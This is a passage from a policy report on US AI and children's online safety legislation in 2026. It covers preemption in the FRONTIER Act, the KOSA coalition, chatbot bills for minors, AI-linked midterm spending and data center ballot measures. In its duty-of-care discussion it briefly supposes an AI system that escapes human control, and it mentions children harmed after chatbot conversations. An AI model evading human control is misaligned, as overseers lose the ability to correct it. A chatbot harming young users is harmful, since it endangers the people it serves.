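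On November 19, after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published an outline that changed the federal standard from a maximum to a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. The new version would also make developers disclose and audit their use of AI systems to build other AI systems. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

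The change addresses Carson's main objection but gives the industry less of what it wanted. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said at a December 1 panel that the point was a consistent national approach. He mentioned state laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether a floor would leave companies with the same patchwork they have now. It probably would in states with strict laws, such as California.

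### Why stopping a law is easier than agreeing on one

A small model with invented numbers shows why the 2025 alliance could win so easily and still not produce a law. In the model, a chamber of 100 members chooses among a moratorium, a federal ceiling, a federal floor and leaving AI to the states, which is the result if it passes nothing.

| Group | Members | Preferences, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
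| Progressives | 45 | Floor, states, ceiling, moratorium |
| States' rights conservatives | 15 | States, floor, ceiling, moratorium |
| Business conservatives | 40 | Moratorium, ceiling, states, floor |

The moratorium loses to leaving AI to the states by 60 votes to 40, and a ceiling loses by the same margin. The floor also loses, by 55 to 45, because the states' rights conservatives who helped defeat the moratorium would rather have no federal rule at all. All 60 members of the winning alliance voted sincerely, but voting together against the moratorium does not commit them to agreeing on what to do next.

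In the model, a law could pass in two ways. Progressives could join the business conservatives to pass a ceiling with strong safety rules, if they came to prefer it to the existing state laws. Obernolte and Trahan attempted roughly this in June, but unions, state legislators and most of the safety groups refused. The other way is to persuade the 15 states' rights conservatives that a floor is better than nothing, which would give it 60 votes. Trahan's November outline moves toward this second option.

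Cornyn's remarks in 2025 suggest that some Republicans would reject a federal floor, because they wanted neither a moratorium nor federal regulation. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia, a state legislator, wants states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud but thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A Republican with that view could support a floor limited to catastrophic risk, though Fiefia himself has no vote in Congress.

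In the Senate that meets in January, Democrats will again need four Republicans, this time to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to pass. In 2025, the four Republicans only had to oppose the same thing as the Democrats. To pass the FRONTIER Act, they would have to accept the same audits, penalties and limits on state power. If the president vetoed the bill, Democrats would need 11 Republicans to override the veto.

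Agreement on blocking the moratorium has therefore not led to agreement on a rule, but it has helped indirectly. Hendrix cites analysts at the law firm DLA Piper who thought the June draft borrowed from frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. If the Senate had kept the moratorium, Congress might have had no working examples to copy. The fight also brought state officials together. Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, co-chair a national task force on state AI policy. More than two dozen members of the House have also joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety.

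Some AI laws pass with support from both parties. Weeks before his moratorium failed, Cruz won approval for a law that requires platforms to remove nude images shared without the subject's consent, whether real or made with AI. That law addressed one harm that hardly anyone defends, whereas a law on advanced models has to settle which companies it covers, who audits them and what the states may add.

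Unless both chambers pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his own bill in Utah's coming session. Section 9(b) as introduced would bar most of what Fiefia's bill requires, while Trahan's floor would let Utah keep any part stricter than the federal law.

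## The Kids Online Safety Act coalition

The senators who rejected the moratorium on state AI laws only had to agree to oppose it. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is a harder test of a left–right coalition because its supporters have to agree on a law to pass. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the bill in February 2022 and have pushed for it since. The Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024, but it was still not law by late 2026.

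### What the duty of care would require

Much of the bill is fairly uncontroversial, such as letting children and their parents turn off autoplay and infinite scroll and opt out of algorithmic recommendations. The fight is mostly about the duty of care, a section that would require online platforms, whenever they design a feature, to take reasonable care to protect people under 17 from certain harms.

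The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) lists the harms in the Senate's latest text, including violent threats, sexual exploitation, the sale of drugs and alcohol, eating disorders, suicidal behavior and compulsive use. Depression and anxiety count only if a clinician could diagnose them and they are related to compulsive use.

"Reasonable care" is a standard from negligence law, so a company would not break the law just because a child came to harm on its platform. Suppose a 14-year-old watches a few dieting videos to the end, and the recommendation system then offers her more extreme ones every night. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could ask whether the company had tested the system on teenagers and what it did with the results.

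Blumenthal calls the bill "content neutral" because it regulates design. Critics answer that a recommendation system works by choosing content, so a company can't make it safer without deciding which videos are harmful. A company worried about lawsuits might stop recommending a support group for people recovering from eating disorders along with dieting videos, since both mention the same subject. This objection is persuasive for recommendations but much weaker for autoplay, which works the same way whatever is on the screen.

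### Two sponsors and the parents

When they introduced the bill, Blumenthal chaired the Senate's consumer protection subcommittee and Blackburn was its senior Republican. A few months earlier they had questioned Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had leaked the company's research on Instagram and teenage girls. The two senators disagree about most other things, but unlike Sanders and Bannon, they wrote one text together and have jointly defended each revision.

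The American Academy of Pediatrics, the American Psychological Association and children's advocacy groups such as Fairplay endorsed the bill. Supporters on the religious right included the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which clergymen of several faiths founded in 1962 to fight obscenity. Snap, X and Microsoft also supported the bill, although NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Snap, has lobbied against both the Senate and House versions.

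The best-known advocates are parents whose children died. Connecticut Public's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026) profiles Tammy Rodriguez, whose 11-year-old daughter, Selena, died by suicide in 2021. Rodriguez began to blame social media apps only after Selena's death, when she saw a law firm's advertisement on Facebook. She sued Meta and Snap, began visiting members of Congress in 2022, and held up Selena's photograph at the 2024 hearing where Mark Zuckerberg apologized to the families. The parents who campaign with her come from across the political spectrum, and some had never been involved in politics before.

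A bereaved mother has an advantage over any politician on a signatory list because Republicans and Democrats can both listen to her story without wondering whose side she is on. But politicians with different bills can each claim her support. When the House debated its weaker version in June 2026, the Republican committee chairman, Brett Guthrie, pointed out two bereaved mothers in the gallery and said that parents like them had helped shape it (Congressional Record, 2026). The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *House Guts KOSA of Key Protections & Adds Preemption Clause* calls the House's rewriting of the bill a "nightmare that dozens of parents are living today".

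### The dispute over transgender content

Early versions of KOSA let state attorneys general enforce the duty of care. Opponents questioned what content a conservative attorney general might blame for teenagers' anxiety or depression. In November 2022, more than 90 LGBTQ and civil rights groups wrote to Congress opposing the bill.

Some of the bill's conservative supporters then confirmed its opponents' fears. In 2023 the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, defended the bill online by saying that keeping transgender content away from children protects them. A video also circulated in which Blackburn named protecting children from transgender influence as a priority for conservatives, shortly before she brought up KOSA. Her office said the two remarks were unrelated. Blumenthal's name on the bill did little to reassure people who had seen the video, and they took Blackburn's support as a warning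 about the bill's purpose. Voters may react the same way to any endorser whose aims they distrust.

In February 2024, the sponsors changed the bill so that only the FTC could enforce the duty of care, though state attorneys general could still enforce other parts. The new text also tied the duty more closely to design features that encourage minors to use a platform more. Four national LGBTQ organizations (GLAAD, GLSEN, the Human Rights Campaign and the Trevor Project) then dropped their opposition without endorsing the bill.

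The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the digital rights group Fight for the Future did not support the Kids Online Safety Act. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology argue that the Senate bill would push platforms to verify everyone's age, and that Congress should pass privacy laws instead. The bill says it does not require age checks, but the Congressional Research Service expects that some companies might adopt them anyway to identify minors.

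Having the FTC enforce the duty made more sense to the left while a Democrat was president. In *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026), Sen. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said he feared that the law could be "weaponized against LGBTQ+ young people", especially given how Trump's FTC was treating transgender children. By then the sponsors had added a provision meant to stop the government from enforcing the duty on the basis of users' protected speech, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*. That might protect a company willing to fight the agency in court, but it would do less for teenagers if the company preferred to remove the material.

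### From 91 votes to a different bill

Only three senators voted against KOSA in July 2024, the Republicans Rand Paul and Mike Lee and the Democrat Ron Wyden. House Republican leaders were the larger obstacle. A House committee approved an altered version that September, but Speaker Mike Johnson said he had concerns about free speech and never brought it to the floor. In December the sponsors agreed on new language with Elon Musk's company X, but the agreement did not change Johnson's mind, and the bill expired weeks later.

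Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced the Kids Online Safety Act in May 2025. The first page of the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) also lists John Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders, as sponsors, and no coalition on AI risk has had comparable support.

The Washington Times (2026) reported that House Republicans rewrote KOSA at least three times in two years, partly to satisfy their own members and partly to help it survive in court. In March 2026 the Energy and Commerce Committee put a version without the duty of care into a package called the KIDS Act and approved the package 28–24, with every Democrat opposed. According to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026), Democrats objected to the missing duty and to a clause that they said would keep states from passing stronger laws.

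Guthrie then negotiated with Frank Pallone, the committee's top Democrat, and on June 29 the House passed a revised package 267–117. Guthrie had used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, so the package passed with 11 votes to spare.

| | Senate KOSA, as amended in August 2026 | KOSA section of the House KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Reasonable care in designing features | Reasonable policies and procedures to address harms |
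| Eating disorders and suicidal behavior | On the list of harms | Not on the list |
| Games, messaging apps and video streaming | Included | Possibly outside the definition (another part of the package has rules for games) |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive |

The House version requires platforms to limit features that encourage compulsive use by minors. Its sponsor, Florida Republican Gus Bilirakis, told colleagues that the bill addressed risks such as eating disorders and self-harm content, but it would not require platforms to have policies for either.

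The last row of the table is contested. Maria Cantwell told reporters that the House's preemption language would have blocked landmark cases against social media companies in California, and Blumenthal wanted no preemption at all, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Pallone said he had written the clause to protect stronger state laws and pending lawsuits. The text supports his account, since it overrides state laws only where they conflict with the federal one and explicitly exempts product liability law and any rule that gives minors more protection. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) calls this a "federal floor". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a critic of the Senate's bill, called the clause "appropriately narrow", according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online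 Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*. Companies could still go to court over what counts as a conflict.

Blackburn and Blumenthal rejected the package within hours, calling it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in a statement from Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee approved their own bill by voice vote on August 5, and Blackburn said 75 senators now supported it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026).

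On September 30 Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Paul objected, arguing that the duty of care would effectively turn companies into government-directed content moderators, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. The sponsors could still ask for an ordinary vote, and 75 supporters are more than enough to end a filibuster. But an ordinary vote would take several days of floor time, a much larger commitment from a leader than sponsoring the bill. Thune, who controls the schedule and is a sponsor himself, had not held one before the Senate left for the elections.

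Forty-five state and territorial attorneys general from both parties urged Congress on November 3 to pass the Senate version, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. The House and Senate bills will expire on January 3, 2027, unless the chambers agree on one text first.

### Did the pairing keep the parties together?

The recorded votes support different conclusions. For the House, the table uses Biometric Update's count by party, which has one fewer yes vote than the 267 reported in EDUCAUSE Review's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act*.

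| Vote | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, KOSA, July 2024 | about 98% | about 96% | about +2 |
| House committee, KIDS Act, March 2026 | 0% | 100% | −100 |
| House, KIDS Act, June 2026 | 55.0% | 83.5% | −28.5 |

Many Democrats still wanted to protect children online but thought the House bill was too weak. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat and pediatrician, voted for it while calling for a duty of care. Others may have shared the concerns of civil liberties groups such as the ACLU, which opposed both bills. The gap in these votes shrank by more than 70 points in under four months because Guthrie and Pallone changed the text, and no new endorser was needed. IAPP's *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* says that House leaders altered or removed the most polarizing parts to get a deal.

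The bill's defenders think the coalition has worked. In Fairplay's *Statement on Senate Commerce Committee Approving KOSA* (2026), Josh Golin, who runs the group, called the Senate version the "most protective, popular, and bipartisan" of the children's online safety bills. On this view, the coalition kept a demanding bill alive through a change of president and several rewrites, and House leaders and the companies that lobbied them are to blame for the bill's failure.

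A less generous reading is that nearly everyone supports the goal in the bill's title, but agreement weakens when Congress has to decide which harms count and who judges them. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that the committee split 15–13 over age checks for pornography websites on the same day it approved KOSA. The age-check measure stalled because too few senators were present.

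The coalition may also have made compromise harder. Rodriguez considers the duty of care critical, and sponsors who have stood beside parents like her for years can't easily give it up. Lori Trahan, who was also negotiating the federal AI bill that month, voted for the KIDS Act because she refused "to tell families to wait for a better political moment". Her position is easier to defend than Blackburn and Blumenthal's if Congress would later strengthen the law, but harder if passing a weak law would reduce the pressure on Congress to act.

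KOSA is good evidence that a left–right pair can hold broad support in the Senate for years. It is weaker evidence that pairing prevents partisan sorting, because Senate party leaders never took opposite sides on it and nobody with Trump's influence over Republicans called the harm to children a hoax. The opponents were also politically mixed, with Paul and the ACLU making similar arguments, so voters could not have inferred their party's position from the list of critics. This evidence covers only politicians' votes. No pollster seems to have asked Democrats and Republicans the same question about the bill over several years, so its effect on public opinion is unknown.

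Australia passed a digital duty of care without a left–right coalition. The Labor government passed it with the help of the small Greens party, by 97 votes to 43 in the lower house and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to WPXI's *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*. The law covers AI chatbots as well as social media, and fines can reach 5% of a company's global revenue. The conservative opposition leader called it "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if he wins in 2028, so it may last only two years. The American coalition has kept supporters in both parties but has not secured a law. Australia's government can pass bills much more easily than a party in Congress can, so American campaigners could not have just chosen the same route.

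### Chatbot bills for minors

Efforts to regulate AI now use the methods behind KOSA and involve several of the same people. The most direct link is Blumenthal, who sponsors the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, with Josh Hawley instead of his usual partner, Blackburn. In September 2025 Hawley chaired a hearing where Megan Garcia and other parents described what had happened to their children after conversations with chatbots, much as Rodriguez and others had done about social media.

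Three of the four children's bills that the Senate Commerce Committee approved in August 2026 were about AI. The committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists them as the CHATBOT Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and a bill on AI toys. Ted Cruz, who had tried to stop states from regulating AI a year earlier, rewrote the CHATBOT Act with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican. Markey, who has worked on children's online privacy for decades, led the AI privacy bill. The Senate had unanimously passed an update of the children's online privacy law in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *House Republicans gut KOSA as they advance new child safety bill*.

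The House's KIDS Act also has a chapter on chatbots, which is milder than the GUARD Act. A chatbot would have to tell a minor at the start that it is an AI system, and again whenever the minor asks. It could not claim to be a licensed professional. It would have to give details of a crisis line if the minor brought up suicide, and suggest a break after three hours of continuous use. Companies would also need policies on sexual exploitation, gambling and drugs.

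States have moved faster. Nebraska's legislature unanimously passed chatbot rules in April 2026, in a bill that also protected farmers' data. HPPR's *After failing to pass online protections for minors, Kansas lawmakers appear eager* (2026) reports that a Democratic legislator in Kansas wants her state to consider something similar. Kansas's attempt to regulate app stores had just failed. The bill passed the state Senate, but the House never took it up after technology lobbyists met with its members.

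The KIDS Act's clause on state laws may turn out to matter more for AI than its chatbot rules. The clause applies to the whole package, so 162 House Republicans have already voted for federal chatbot rules that leave stricter state laws in force. Trahan's November outline for the FRONTIER Act would treat state laws on advanced models the same way. Ted Lieu, one of the Democrats who had dismissed her June draft with its freeze on state laws, voted for the KIDS Act and told Politico that its preemption was a floor and not a ceiling (Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*). Republicans can no longer say that their party never votes for a floor, but they may be less willing to accept one for advanced AI, where the companies and the White House both want a single national standard.

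### What AI campaigners could copy

Campaigners on catastrophic risk can copy Blackburn and Blumenthal by finding two legislators who will sign one text and stay with it for years. Hawley and Blumenthal may already be doing this with their bill on advanced models. Campaigners can also learn from the changes of 2024, when the sponsors asked LGBTQ groups how an opponent might misuse the law and then took enforcement power away from some of the people who might misuse it. Conservatives could reasonably ask how an opponent might misuse AI licensing. An agency under a Democratic president might delay a model it considered offensive, and one under a Republican might delay a model from a company that had criticized him. Markey's second thoughts about the FTC suggest that sponsors should assume the other party will run whatever agency they choose.

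The duty of care itself is harder to transfer to AI. A regulator can judge whether a social media company took reasonable care by comparing it with other companies and looking at what happened to its users. AI developers have much less experience of what works against a system that escapes human control, and a single failure might be catastrophic. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

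Campaigners on AI risk also have no equivalent of the parents. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) includes a photograph of a memorial in Los Angeles where giant smartphones show the faces of 50 dead children. Nobody can build such a memorial for people who might die in an AI catastrophe. Psychologists have found that people give more to help identifiable victims. In an experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007), people gave about twice as much money to help one named girl in Mali as to help millions of hungry people described by statistics, and adding the statistics to the girl's story reduced what they gave. A researcher like Jacob Coxon can tell senators what he saw at Anthropic, but they have to take his word that the danger is real.

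People who have already been harmed can also sue. Rodriguez filed her lawsuit in January 2022, before KOSA was introduced in Congress. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a settlement with most states that is worth up to about $17 billion and limits how minors use its platforms. A court still has to approve the settlement, but it didn't require a vote in Congress. Someone who expects an AI system to cause a disaster in 2030 has a much weaker case today.

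Garcia and the other parents who spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly bring some of KOSA's advantages to the AI coalition. They make it easier for legislators of both parties to act on AI, but they most urgently want protection from chatbots. A senator can vote for warnings, crisis lines and break reminders, and tell voters that he has regulated AI, without affecting the development of superintelligence.

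## Spending on both parties and on one in the 2026 elections

Unlike a signatory list, campaign money can reward or punish a legislator. In the 2026 congressional elections, some supporters of AI regulation, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart's Public First network, backed friendly candidates in both parties, while others, Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance, mostly attacked Republicans.

### Two networks with friends in both parties

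Carson runs the super PAC Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Stewart runs Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Both groups belong to a network under Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million, by Gage's count.

Carson and Stewart were responding to Leading the Future, an industry network that wants light federal rules to override state laws. Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It also has a committee for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and gave each $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

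The table shows what the two networks had spent by July, in millions of dollars, according to Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by technology companies.

| Network | For Democrats | Against Democrats | For Republicans | Against Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 15.6 | 0 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| Leading the Future | 7.2 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 0 |

Public First had spent three times as much supporting Democrats as supporting Republicans. Most of the difference seems to come from a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on advanced AI models. AI groups on the two sides spent $27 million on the race, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who told both sides in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of them.

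The industry's victory over Bores also cost it future donations. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and that Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future's super PAC, said he would not give again.

Voters rarely saw that either network was bipartisan or concerned with AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) described generic advertisements that fitted each candidate's party. One for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, quoted Trump's praise of her, and one for an Oregon Democrat said she stood up to "big pharma". A Republican watching the first would not have learned that a Democrat co-founded Public First. Leaving this out avoids the risk that a disliked name will repel voters, but Public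 First's results therefore cannot show whether left–right pairs persuade anyone.

### Results in November

Both networks had largely withdrawn by the general election. They put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarized in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

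Estimates of total spending vary. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and NDTV Profit puts Leading the Future's total at $54 million or more. Gage's totals from election filings are $27.9 million for the industry side and $44.4 million for all the groups on the other side. The larger figures probably include advertising that the networks did not have to report as support for a federal candidate.

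| Group | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Back candidates in both parties | 10 of 17 won |
| Leading the Future | Back candidates in both parties, mostly in safe seats | 41 of 48 won, with two races uncalled |
| Tomorrow Together | Attack Republicans | All 6 targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Attack candidates friendly to the industry | All 5 targets lost |

Gage names nine general-election candidates Public First backed. All four Democrats won, including Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had written AI laws in their states. Of the five Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

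In one Florida district, the two networks backed opposing candidates. Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer, and Leading the Future spent over $300,000 in the primaries on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Moskowitz won. If the networks judged the two men correctly, a voter who cared only about AI safety should have voted Republican.

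The eleven losing targets include Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups attacked him. Of the ten people targeted, nine were Republicans and one was a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California.

### Why the wave makes the records hard to read

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Krugman's early estimate, in *It Wasn't (Just) the Economy, Stupid*, put their lead in the national popular vote at 13 to 14 points. Democrats would have won many races without any AI money.

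Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the nine Republican targets had a 90% chance of losing in such a year without the advertisements. If the races were independent, all nine would lose 39% of the time. If the advertisements raised each chance to 95%, all nine would lose 63% of the time. Nine losses are therefore only 1.6 times as likely if the advertisements worked. Someone who was 50% confident beforehand that the advertisements worked should now be 62% confident. The evidence is even weaker because candidates of one party tend to lose together in a wave.

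Public First's record is just as hard to interpret. The Democrats it supported won and most of the Republicans lost, as one would expect in a Democratic wave whether or not the group's strategy was good. Leading the Future has the best record of the groups that supported candidates, but mainly because it backed so many who were going to win anyway.

The wave cannot explain Gomez's loss. The Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against him, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. It spent another $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. His defeat is the best evidence that the group's money mattered, but it doesn't show whether attacking Republicans works.

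Exit polls leave it unclear how much AI contributed to the wave. The economy was the top issue for 39% of voters and the state of democracy for 33%, according to The American Conservative's *The Midterms Prove Left-Populism Is Rising*. Yet 56% told NBC that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor. These results are compatible because voters can have several major factors besides their top issue.

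### Comparing candidates with their expected vote

A fairer test would compare each candidate with similar candidates in districts where no AI group spent money. Researchers would match districts by 2024 vote and by whether the incumbent was running, then use the average swing in the matched districts to predict each candidate's result.

If Trump won a district by 5 points and the matched districts swung 15 points toward the Democrats, the Republican would be expected to lose by 10. If he loses by 13 after Tomorrow Together attacks him, the advertisements may have cut his margin by 3 points. If he loses by 7, they probably had no effect. A Republican who lost the same district by 6 with Public First's support would count as a success for the network because he did 4 points better than expected, even though the table of results would count him as a loss.

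The published statewide results allow a crude version of this. The swing in the table is Trump's 2024 lead plus the Democrat's 2026 lead. Trump's leads in Ohio and Texas are minimums, because The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation* gives them only as "double digits."

| Election | Trump's lead, 2024 | Democratic lead, 2026 | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 1.5 | 13–14 | about 15 |
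| Ohio, Senate | at least 10 | 4.9 | at least 15 |
| South Carolina, Senate | 18 | at most 7 | 18–25 |
| Texas, governor | at least 10 | about 7 | at least 17 |

Husted faced attacks from both populist groups, and his opponent, Sherrod Brown, called him "the face of data centers", but he seems to have done about as badly as the national swing would predict. Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina did worse than that. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a linked committee had spent $4.8 million supporting her, and her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The money may have hurt her, or she may have been a weak candidate. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won after calling for a halt to data center construction, but her win may also reflect the state's large number of Hispanic voters, a group that Krugman says turned massively against Trump.

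According to The Blaze's *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders — tech won the midterms* (2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, found that Democrats running for governor did better if they did not support data center bans. This comparison also needs to be adjusted for the expected vote, since the candidates who supported bans may have been running in states that were harder for Democrats to win.

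Matching can mislead because groups read private polls before they spend and may pick candidates who are already doing unusually well or badly. A group could avoid this by listing 40 similar districts and advertising in a random half of them, as Larsen and colleagues did when they randomized Trump's vaccine advertisement by county. But this would mean leaving some winnable races alone, which few campaigns would willingly do.

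Even a good estimate of the spending's effect would measure votes won, but the groups want laws. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Public First should be judged partly by whether the Republicans it helped, including Ricketts, vote for safeguards.

The two strategies also interfere with each other. The Guardrails Alliance's sister organization, Guardrails Action, helped commission a poll in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. It found that about three-quarters of voters, including about three in five Republicans, would be less likely to support a candidate funded by AI companies' super PACs, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). Public First depends on Anthropic's money, so if the Guardrails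 groups succeed in turning voters against AI money, they will hurt the candidates Public First supports.

### Data centers on local ballots

Voters approved 44 local measures restricting data centers in November, and only one community, Harwood, North Dakota, sided with the industry, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Other counts differ slightly. Ohio had 21 of the measures, including 11 outright bans that passed with about 73% of the vote on average, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. In Piqua, voters also removed the mayor and two other city commissioners who had approved a data center for Meta.

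WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) calls the voters' concerns bipartisan, and arithmetic partly supports that. Husted won 45.1% of the Ohio vote. In a town that voted like the state, even if everyone else favored a data center ban, one with 73% support must have won at least 40% of Husted's voters. By the same calculation, the minimum would be 71% in Perry, where restrictions passed with 87%. Researchers could get better figures by comparing precincts. If support for a ban hardly falls as Husted's share of the vote rises, Republicans and Democrats agreed.

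They did so without famous signatories, and even though Trump had said that communities rejecting data centers would become "backwards and poor". Local residents and lawyers organized through Conserve Ohio, a group that helped more than a dozen communities draft their measures. People could judge the issue by their own electricity bills and by the noise and water use they expected. It also helped that a Republican could vote for Husted and against the data center on the same day.

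The bans are weak evidence about AI risk, though. Angela Huffman, who helped organize opposition in Upper Sandusky, does not oppose AI in general, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). A company that can't build in one place can train the same model elsewhere. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that the places that voted were not a random sample, since opponents usually had to get a measure onto the ballot first, and that some measures only changed zoning or required approval.

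The agreement between Republicans and Democrats may not last once the issue gets national attention. Sanders has used the results to argue for a national ban, and Ohio's Democratic governor-elect, Amy Acton, has proposed a conditional moratorium. Conserve Ohio hopes to put a statewide ban on large data centers to voters in 2027. If Republican support drops sharply in towns that have already voted once, that will be good evidence that the issue has begun to divide voters by party.

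### A Democratic Congress with a Republican president

From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Hawley and Blumenthal spent September asking Republican leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. The immediate gain for the coalition is that Schumer will decide whether to hold that vote in the new Senate. Republicans who told reporters they took AI risks seriously could then have to vote on the bill.

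Schumer and Jeffries have not said what they will do. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint committee on AI. In the House, Jeffries had left open the possibility of a special panel, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their powers.

House Democrats will be able to pass a bill without Republicans, but they still have reason to bargain with them. The bill would need Republican votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would also take about 31 House Republicans. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, has told supporters of regulation to build "a broad coalition" because of the Senate's 60-vote rule. His advice is sound, but it also suits his funders, because each additional senator whose vote is needed can ask for a weaker bill.

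The wave also removed some of the Republicans most likely to help. Susan Collins of Maine, who had backed the amendment against the moratorium on state AI laws, lost her seat, and Thom Tillis is retiring. Many of the House Republicans who lost came from competitive districts, and those who remain will tend to hold safer seats, where a primary is a bigger danger than the general election. But one of the three chairs of the new House AI caucus is a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas.

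States may act first, since a Democratic House is unlikely to override their AI laws. Democrats will have 30 governors and have taken full control of six more state governments.

Congress could restrict chip exports even sooner. After a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia in November, Mike Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding limits on chip sales to the annual defense bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, which is close to what Bannon asked for at the Pro-Human Assembly. Trump would have to veto the whole defense bill to stop the ban.
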